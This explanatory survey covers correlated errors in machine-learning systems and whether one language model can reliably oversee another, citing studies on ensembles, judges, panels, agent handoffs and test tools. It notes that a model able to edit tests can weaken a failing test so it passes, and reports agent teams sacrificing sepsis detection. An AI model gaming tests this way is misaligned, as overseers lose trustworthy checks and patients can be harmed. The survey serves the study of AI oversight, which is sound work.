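If two companies train pedestrian detectors on the same public street images, and nearly everyone in those images is on a pavement or a crosswalk, both networks may learn to use the crosswalk's stripes as a clue and miss people who cross elsewhere. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) suggests that such shortcuts are one reason image classifiers make similar errors, since any sufficiently flexible network will learn them. Both networks are also affected by labelling errors and gaps in the images. Neither learns to detect people in wheelchairs if the annotators never marked them as pedestrians, or if the images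 don't include any.

Two detectors trained on different images can still make some of the same mistakes. Developers often start with a pretrained base, a network that has already learned general visual patterns from millions of images, and fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own task. If two detectors share a base that turns a grey coat and a wet road into nearly the same numbers, both may have trouble telling them apart. Two networks with the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, may both shrink the image early on and lose the detail that shows a distant child. They may also share a training objective, the score that training improves. If that score counts a missed child and a missed traffic cone equally, both networks will do best on whatever is common in the data, even when less common objects matter more.

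### N-version machine learning

Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) adapted N-version programming to trained models. A designer can vary the model, the input or both. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* gives the example of a car with two cameras and two networks that read traffic lights. Both networks can share one camera, one network can process images from both cameras, or each network can have its own camera.

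In Machida's example, each network misreads 20 percent of inputs, and a system that uses two answers fails only if both are wrong. If two networks read the same image, the failure rate depends on α, the share of one network's errors that the other also makes. When α is 0.5, the system fails on 0.5 × 20 = 10 percent of inputs. If one network reads two images, the failure rate depends on β, the probability that the network misreads the second image after misreading the first. When β is 0.4, the system fails 0.4 × 20 = 8 percent of the time.

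Suppose two networks each classify a different image. If the first network fails on its image, there is a 0.4 probability that it would also have failed on the second image, and in that case the second network fails half the time. Otherwise, the second network fails with probability 0.125, because the inputs that only it gets wrong make up 10 percent of all inputs, and the first network gets 80 percent right. Both networks fail with probability 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125), or 5.5 percent, compared with 4 percent if their failures were independent.

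Models can share many more errors than they would if they failed independently. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida trained three models on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 more. The models were a convolutional network, a standard design for images; a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes. The network misread 109 digits and the forest 293. If their errors were independent, both would have misread about 3 of the same digits, but they both misread 82. This gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 26 and a phi of about 0.45.

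Machida also compared three neural networks with different architectures, on the digits and on 2,520 Belgian traffic signs. A majority vote fails if at least two models are wrong, and the published figures imply the following counts:

| Test | Errors by each model | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three kinds of model | 109, 293, 296 | 66 | 193 |
| Digits, three neural networks | 89, 109, 155 | 29 | 90 |
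| Traffic signs, three neural networks | 130, 157, 247 | 64 | 149 |

Voting never beat the best single model. In the first row, it corrected 20 digits that only the convolutional network misread, but the other two models outvoted that network on 104 digits that it read correctly. Machida concludes from this that a vote beats the best model only if the errors unique to that model outnumber the errors shared by only the other two.

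Machida recommends diverse models mainly for detecting errors through disagreement. But on the digits, disagreement among the three kinds of model is certain to reveal only 43 of the network's 109 errors. It would also flag 330 digits that the network classified correctly.

When Machida added slight random noise to the digits, the convolutional network still misread 93 of the 109 it had originally misread. With each digit shifted two pixels to the left instead, it misread only 70 of those 109 but made 393 errors overall. These results are a reason for caution about designs that run one network on slightly altered copies of the same image.

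### Seeds, architectures and training data

The easiest way to get a second network is to train the same design again with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Engineers call a group of such networks a deep ensemble. Averaging their outputs usually improves accuracy, but larger changes to the training make the networks' mistakes differ more.

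In their simulated driving experiment, Nagao and Machida paired a detector called YOLOv8n with several others. The table shows the average share of objects in an image that both detectors got wrong:

| Second detector | Wrong for both |
|---|---|
| None | 19.4% |
| YOLOv5n, from the same family | 15.6% |
| YOLOv11n, from the same family | 14.5% |
| RT-DETR, a different design | 9.6% |
| FCOS, a different design | 7.8% |

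The measure overstates how useful some pairs are. If one detector reports an object that isn't there and the other doesn't, the pair counts as having one right answer, so a detector with unusual false alarms looks like a good partner. The highest-scoring pair included SSD, the least accurate of the five detectors that the researchers scored individually. Changing the camera helped less than changing the network. A single network with five cameras got 9.7 percent of objects wrong in every view, while five networks sharing one camera were all wrong on the same 4.4 percent of objects.

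Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern in a small test on 500 photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. In another test, they trained eight models to predict house prices and withheld a different piece of information from each. The models' errors were still at least moderately correlated, most strongly when the missing information mattered little. Giving two channels different inputs therefore does little to make their errors differ if both still have the inputs that largely determine the answer.

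Some changes make less difference than a developer might expect. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, a 2023 study, found that classifiers with different training labels or pretrained bases still judged images alike. Their judgments were more similar to each other's than to people's.

Changing the training data can make two networks' errors differ more than changing the architecture does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared a network trained on ordinary photos with one of the same design trained on photos repainted in the style of various paintings, which makes surface texture a poor clue. The errors of these two networks were less alike than those of two networks with different architectures trained on the same ordinary photos.

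The broadest comparison, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), covers 82 models that classify photos from ImageNet, a standard test set. For each pair of models, it measured how often exactly one was right. This happened least when only the random seed differed, and increasingly often when the models differed in training settings, architecture, objective and dataset, in that order. Most of the models were between 74 and 78 percent accurate, so differences in accuracy explain little of the trend. But the pairs that differed most tended to have both different objectives and different datasets, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

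One pair combined a standard network with ALIGN, which had learned from web images and their captions. Alone, the standard network was right on 76.5 percent of photos and ALIGN on 75.5 percent. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 83.4 percent, about 30 percent fewer errors than the better network made alone. Even so, if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 5.8 percent of photos. Another model trained on captions was better than the standard network at recognising man-made things but worse with nature, so each tended to be confident where the other was weak.

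### Unfamiliar and misleading inputs

Ensembles help with unfamiliar inputs, but much less than a safety engineer would want. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a deep ensemble on small photos of ten kinds of object. Its accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on ordinary photos to 57.5 percent on heavily corrupted ones, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from under 1 percentage point to about 21. It still did better than a single network and two methods that approximate an ensemble but need less computation.

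Developers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement involves no comparison with the training data. If all the networks have learned similar solutions, they can agree closely on a wrong answer. Developers therefore have to test whether the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

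Deliberately misleading inputs provide further evidence that networks learn the same things. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that images altered slightly to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks trained on entirely separate images. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks pick up faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right label. If two networks have learned the same pattern, changing it in an image can fool both.

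*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) supports this explanation with evidence from ordinary errors. Pairs of networks that had learned more of the same features generally made more of the same mistakes. Among networks with the same architecture, even the pair with the least overlap shared far more errors than they would by chance.

A vote among networks protects against misleading inputs only to the extent that those inputs fool the networks independently, as *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows mathematically. Suppose an altered image has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of five networks. If these chances are independent, it fools a majority 5.8 percent of the time. If an image that fools one network always fools the rest, the vote fails 20 percent of the time, as often as a single network would.

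### Blind spots in shared data

When many companies use the same algorithm, for example to screen job applicants, they all repeat its mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this "algorithmic monoculture" can lead to worse decisions overall, even under normal conditions and when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere, but gives more weight to the objection that monoculture uses information less effectively than a mix of algorithms.

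Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examined how far a developer can avoid shared failures when every model learns from the same dataset. They distinguish failures caused by the sample of training examples from failures caused by randomness in training. Suppose each training run uses a new sample and a new random seed, and 10 percent of runs produce a network that misses a particular pedestrian. If the cause is that 10 percent of samples are misleading and make every seed fail, then any number of networks trained on one sample would all miss the pedestrian 10 percent of the time. If instead every sample is adequate but 10 percent of seeds turn out badly, two networks would both miss the pedestrian 1 percent of the time, and three would do so 0.1 percent of the time.

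Cohen and colleagues prove that new seeds help if the training method is "replicable", meaning that a given seed nearly always leads to the same answer whichever sample the network learns from. Let q be the probability that one run gets an input wrong, and ρ the probability that two samples lead the same seed to different answers. For at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples, the probability that all k networks fail is at most

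(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three networks, the limit is 2.7 percent for at least nine in ten samples, and the rest have no guarantee. Replicable training also needs so much data that Cohen and colleagues think training each network on its own sample is more efficient, unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

New seeds can't supply information that the sample lacks. Let γ be the highest acceptable probability that all the models fail on a particular input. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the developer needs t times as much data as for one accurate model, where

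t = Ω(log(1/γ))

The symbol Ω means that t must be at least some constant times the logarithm. This bound doesn't depend on the number of models, so training more of them can't make up for too little data. The proof covers any number of models below 1/(2ε), where ε is the error rate allowed for each. If each model may be wrong 1 percent of the time, the proof covers up to 49 models.

Suppose wheelchair users make up one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that a car meets, and nothing a network learns from other pedestrians helps it recognise them. If p is the group's share, the probability that N randomly chosen examples include nobody from the group is (1 − p)ᴺ:

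| Training examples | Probability that the group is absent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 7,000 | 0.09% |
| 14,000 | less than 1 in a million |

If one type of pedestrian is absent from the training data, every network misses it, however many the developer trains. A network could avoid this by classifying every unfamiliar object as a pedestrian, but it would raise too many false alarms to count as accurate.

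Real networks may do better than this example, because they can learn something about a person in a wheelchair from other people sitting down. But real data can also be less representative than a random sample. If a company films only in places that wheelchair users can't reach, even a million images won't include any wheelchair users.

### Splitting the data

A developer with one dataset and two networks can train both on all of it or give each network half. Splitting the data gives each network less to learn from, so each will usually make more mistakes on its own, but misleading examples in one half affect only the network trained on that half.

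Suppose a network misses a particular pedestrian 6 percent of the time if it learns from all the data, and 10 percent if it learns from half. If the sample of training data causes all these failures, two networks trained on everything both miss the pedestrian 6 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent for two networks trained on separate halves. If the random seed causes them instead, it's better to train both networks on everything, because they both miss the pedestrian only 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36 percent of the time.

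Splitting the training images between two networks does not help if the problem is a missing group. In the wheelchair example, a set of 2,000 images has a 14 percent chance of including no wheelchair users. If the developer splits the set, each half has a 37 percent chance of including none, and the chance that both halves include none is still 0.37 × 0.37 = 14 percent. Each network is therefore much more likely to have the blind spot than a single network trained on all 2,000 images.

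Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that splitting the training data can help in general. Let n be the number of examples in each half, and d a measure of how flexible the models are. The average rate at which two models trained on separate halves both fail is at most proportional to d/n. For some problems, one model trained on all the data has an error rate proportional to at least (d/n) × log(n/d), and using that model twice doesn't reduce it. If n is 1,000 times d, the logarithm is about 7, although the constants in the two formulas also matter. The result assumes perfect labels and a type of model that can represent the right answer exactly. Without the second assumption, both halves may lead to the same mistakes. The result also compares splitting only with two identical copies, which are easier to beat than two networks trained on all the data with different seeds.

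Experiments on splitting the training data have had mixed results. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes classifiers that learned from separate examples and used separate features. Their errors had a covariance of around 0.01, which is close to independence, since two identical classifiers that are right 60 percent of the time would have a covariance of 0.24. But Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ensembles trained on subsets of the data were no more accurate than one network trained on all of it. The two results are compatible, because an ensemble whose members share fewer errors can still be no more accurate if each member is weaker. Splitting the data is therefore better suited to a pair of networks in which either can trigger the brakes than to a system that has to combine the networks' answers into one.

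### Building on the same base

Fine-tuning two networks on separate parts of the data doesn't help much if both inherit a blind spot from the same pretrained base. Suppose one base in ten has a blind spot that makes networks built on it miss a certain kind of obstacle 90 percent of the time, while networks built on other bases miss it 1 percent of the time. A network on a randomly chosen base then misses the obstacle 9.9 percent of the time. Two networks on separately chosen bases both miss it about 1 percent of the time. If they share a base but otherwise fail independently, both miss it 8.1 percent of the time.

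*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from the same base also tend to settle on similar solutions, which limits the benefit of combining them in an ensemble. The problem is worse if developers freeze the base and train only separate final layers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that these layers receive the same features, labels and objective, so they may make nearly the same predictions even if their parameters differ. It proposes an extra training objective that encourages the layers to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

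Experiments on shared components have had mixed results. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict several facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same set of people or from separate sets. Individual error rates were almost identical either way, but models that shared training data generally failed more often on the same person.

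Bommasani and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that networks built on a shared base had less overlap in their failures than networks trained from scratch. They trained the networks to detect earrings or necklaces in photos of celebrities. The shared base was CLIP, which had learned from a far larger collection of images and captions. The researchers suspect that the networks trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the celebrity photos, while CLIP's broader training protected against this. Among the networks that used CLIP, failures overlapped more when the base stayed frozen than when the researchers fine-tuned it. All these networks had different tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about two channels that do the same job.

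Li and colleagues found that a base that led to many errors on one set of images tended to do so on others. They compared average error rates across different tasks, so their results show that a weak base tends to weaken the networks built on it, but not whether two networks built on the same base would miss the same pedestrian.

Measuring how much overlap comes from shared training is also difficult. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much could come from hard questions instead, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. When they accounted for difficulty in an analysis of language models, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared or reversed. Joint failures are equally dangerous whichever the cause, but the remedy may differ. If fog hides a pedestrian from every camera network, the car needs a different sensor, because training another camera network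 differently won't help.

The estimate of difficulty also depends on which models researchers compare. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models, including 40 random forests, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests alone, the errors seemed independent after allowing for difficulty. Adding other kinds of model showed that the forests shared mistakes, because the other models did better on some inputs that were hard for every forest. A company that tests only similar networks could likewise conclude that an input is hard for any system when it is hard only for networks of that kind.

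## Can one language model reliably check another?

Companies increasingly use language models to check the work of other language models, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The checking model may grade answers, look for bugs in code or decide whether an action can go ahead. Self-driving cars use the same doer-and-checker arrangement, but here the checker is another large network, too complicated for anyone to verify. The checker's value depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

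Four arrangements are common, and each relies on a different assumption about errors:

| Arrangement | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One model answers a question many times, and software picks the most common answer | The right answer is the one the model gives most often |
| Reviewer or judge | A second model accepts, rejects or scores the answer | The second model notices mistakes that the first one made |
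| Panel | Several models answer or judge, and software takes a vote | Most members rarely make the same mistake at once |
| Tools | A model runs the code, tests it or submits a proof to a proof checker | The tests or the specification describe what people want |

### Asking one model many times

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, works well if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. A vote over 64 answers is then right only about 20 percent of the time, and that figure falls towards zero as more answers are added.

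Voting over repeated samples from a model can often lower accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems and found that voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on most of the problems. The level of agreement among the samples did not reliably predict when this would happen.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives every time it is asked the same question. A model answered each question 16 times, once with randomness switched off and 15 times with it on, and a wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In two families of models, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. So as models improve, checking a model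 by sampling it repeatedly misses a growing share of its remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that treats variation in meaning among a model's answers as a sign of error. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

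Reasoning at length before answering may make this problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on.

A second model often doesn't repeat the first model's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That is a good reason to ask a second model, but the figure comes from one pair of models. It also understates the overlap because it leaves out questions on which Llama usually, but not always, gave the same wrong answer.

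### How often do models share a wrong answer?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
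| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| If they picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

The baseline, which assumes random picking, is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on Helm. Even two unrelated models should agree more often than the baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes this to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive wrong option.

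Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. Models from the same company did so 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. The estimates also imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. On Helm, choosing two models this accurate increased the overlap much more than choosing two from the same company.

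Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

### CAPA

The phi coefficient records whether two models fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. The difference matters for a checker, because two different wrong answers at least reveal that something is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that counts different wrong answers as disagreement:

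CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4 percent, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of those. Chance agreement is therefore 64 + 1.3 = 65.3 percent.

Now suppose both models are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 12, they agree on 81 questions, and CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. If their wrong answers differ on all 12, they agree on 72 questions, and CAPA is about 0.19. Phi is 0.5 in both cases. The full version of CAPA also accounts for the models' confidence by using the probability each model assigns to every option.

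Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of this. The models that they and Kim and colleagues studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued in the much stronger models available now.

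### Judges that prefer similar models

Shared mistakes distort the scores that one model gives another. Suppose a judge model marks answers by whether they match its own. If another model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, the judge gets the same 60 right, and both give the same wrong answer to 12 others, the judge gives that model a score of 72. A model that is better than the judge can score too low, because it loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects, and the most overrated models often came from the judge's own company.

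Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 percent, compared with 51 percent for the Llama model).

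Models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how convincing each model's errors generally were. They had also hidden which model wrote each answer, so hiding authorship doesn't solve the problem.

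### How many votes is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average phi of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine judges, from seven developers, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between judges (phi) was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

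All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors are minority opinions. Kohli estimated that human disagreement explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main test. But a sentence that is easy for people can still be hard for every model, so this doesn't show that shared training caused the rest.

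A vote can also reject correct answers that some of the models give. For 98.4 percent of the questions on the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent.

A panel can still beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every single judge. A panel's value therefore depends on how accurate the other members are compared with the best one, as well as on how many independent votes it is worth. In this panel, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

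A group of models cannot reach the right answer by voting if none of them gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model in a group of up to 67 got the same question wrong. This almost never happened on multiple-choice tests, but it did happen on open-ended mathematics and coding problems. It also happened on science questions asked without answer options, but almost never when the same questions included them. One likely reason is that, when so many models choose from a few options, some model will pick the right one by luck. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make groups of models look more useful than they would be for work without a list of answers.

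### Does a different family help?

The SynthAVE result suggests choosing a checker from a different model family, but a less correlated checker is better only if it is also accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

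A modest drop in the correlation between two models' errors brings only a small benefit. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. About 9.8 percent of false claims will pass both models if the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with a better one, which accepts 15 percent of false claims, has about the same effect.

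*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found no benefit from using an auditor from a different model family than the judge. The researchers expected an auditor from Google's Gemma family to share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than another Qwen model would, but the Gemma model and the larger Qwen model made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one helped more.

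Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

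### The handoff experiment

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in steps and pass work to one another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often two agents fail together. In each of 18,000 simulated missions, one agent worked on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist, then handed over to a second agent. Ordinary software, not another model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements.

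The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another copy of it, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from Google, with 6,000 missions for each:

| Second agent | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both, if independent | Both failed, when either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% | 36% | 15% | 90% |
| Ministral 8B | 51% | 38% | 20% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 33% | 14% | 79% |

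When both agents were copies of one model, the second failed on 92 percent of the missions where the first had failed, and on only 1.4 percent of the others. Using different models weakened this correlation, but the failures were still far from independent.

Changing the vendor as well brought no consistent further reduction. The last column rises from 74 percent for the Ministral pair to 79 percent for the Gemma pair because Ministral 8B often failed alone, which lowers its percentage. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also compared odds ratios, which don't change merely because one agent fails more often overall. An odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It was 784 for two copies, 131 for the Ministral pair and 107 for the Gemma pair. The difference between the Ministral and Gemma pairs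 could easily be due to chance.

In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can corrupt the second agent's input, so both can fail without sharing a weakness. But in smaller experiments where the agents worked on the same mission separately, two copies of the same model still failed together more often than different models did. The main experiment is too limited to support a general rule about vendors, because it used only three small models, with one substitute from the same vendor and one from another. Ministral 8B was also weaker than the model it replaced, so the effect of using a different model is hard to separate from the effect of using a less capable one.

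Each mission required both agents to succeed, so the overlap in their failures helped. With two copies, 60 percent of missions succeeded, compared with 38 percent if the same failures had been independent. If the second agent had been a backup for the first, the same overlap would have removed most of the backup's value.

### Where a second model does help

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine kinds of task. They imagined a system that keeps asking one model for answers until a second model accepts one. The checker's benefit is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all the first model's answers that are right.

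Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, and its checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87 percent of accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 percentage points. If the checker makes many of the same errors as the model and accepts 70 percent of wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

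In the experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers, but not their own. Checking helped more with mathematical and logical tasks than with factual questions. This makes sense, because a checker can redo a calculation, but reading an answer more carefully won't help if the checker has learned the same false fact.

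These gains are compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' results because the tasks differed. Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims, while Lu and colleagues' checkers judged whole answers that another model had written. A model is more likely to accept a flawed argument if it would have produced that argument itself.

The checker also has to be capable enough to find the other model's errors. On frontier mathematics problems, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that errors by a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, were easier to catch than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a checker, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to identify errors in the stronger models' answers. A cheap model may therefore work well as a checker until a company upgrades the model being checked.

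*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well language models could find 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the best outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing two. A lightweight outside model did no better than Opus 4.6. Song also had to exclude some records of uncertain origin.

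A company can also choose a panel by measuring how different the models are, rather than by model family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts by compressing them, much as a zip program would. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they have patterns in common. Pairs of models with fewer common patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Panels of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels chosen at random. They gave only slightly more right answers, because on some of the questions that the random panels got wrong, no three models in the diverse panels agreed. This is still an improvement if a person can deal with the unanswered questions.

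Any checker that can change answers will also make some correct ones wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts "rescues", in which a wrong answer becomes right, separately from "regressions", in which a right answer becomes wrong. If a checker produces 6 rescues and 4 regressions per 100 answers, accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points. In the paper's experiments on competition mathematics, a second model could improve a weaker one's answers, but using both was not clearly better than using the more accurate model alone.

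### Compilers, tests and proof checkers

A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. None of these tools was trained on the same text as the model, and a plausible but wrong explanation doesn't affect their results. Their failures therefore have little in common with a language model's, so for anything they can check, they usually make better second channels than another model does.

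But these tools can check only what someone has written down. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the numbers in the output be in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

Tests can also miss faults because they cover only some inputs, which is how the worst of the coding agents' anti-missile programs passed its acceptance tests.

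Tools provide a much less independent check if the model that writes the program also writes the tests. Suppose a shop asks for a discount on orders over $100, and the model misreads this as $100 or more. It writes a program that gives the discount on an order of exactly $100 and a test that checks for that discount, so the test passes even though the program is wrong. If the model can edit the tests while it works, it can also weaken a failing test so that it passes.

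Language models and tools can therefore do different parts of the checking. A proof checker can't determine whether a specification matches what the shop asked for, but a person or a second model can compare the two, and the specification is often much shorter than the program. Once the specification is right, the tool can check the program against it without relying on either model's judgment.

### Teams that check less

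Adding agents can reduce checking, even if each agent would have checked its work when working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

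The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. It could treat at most 14 within the budget, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

Teams tended to sacrifice patient safety, catching a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

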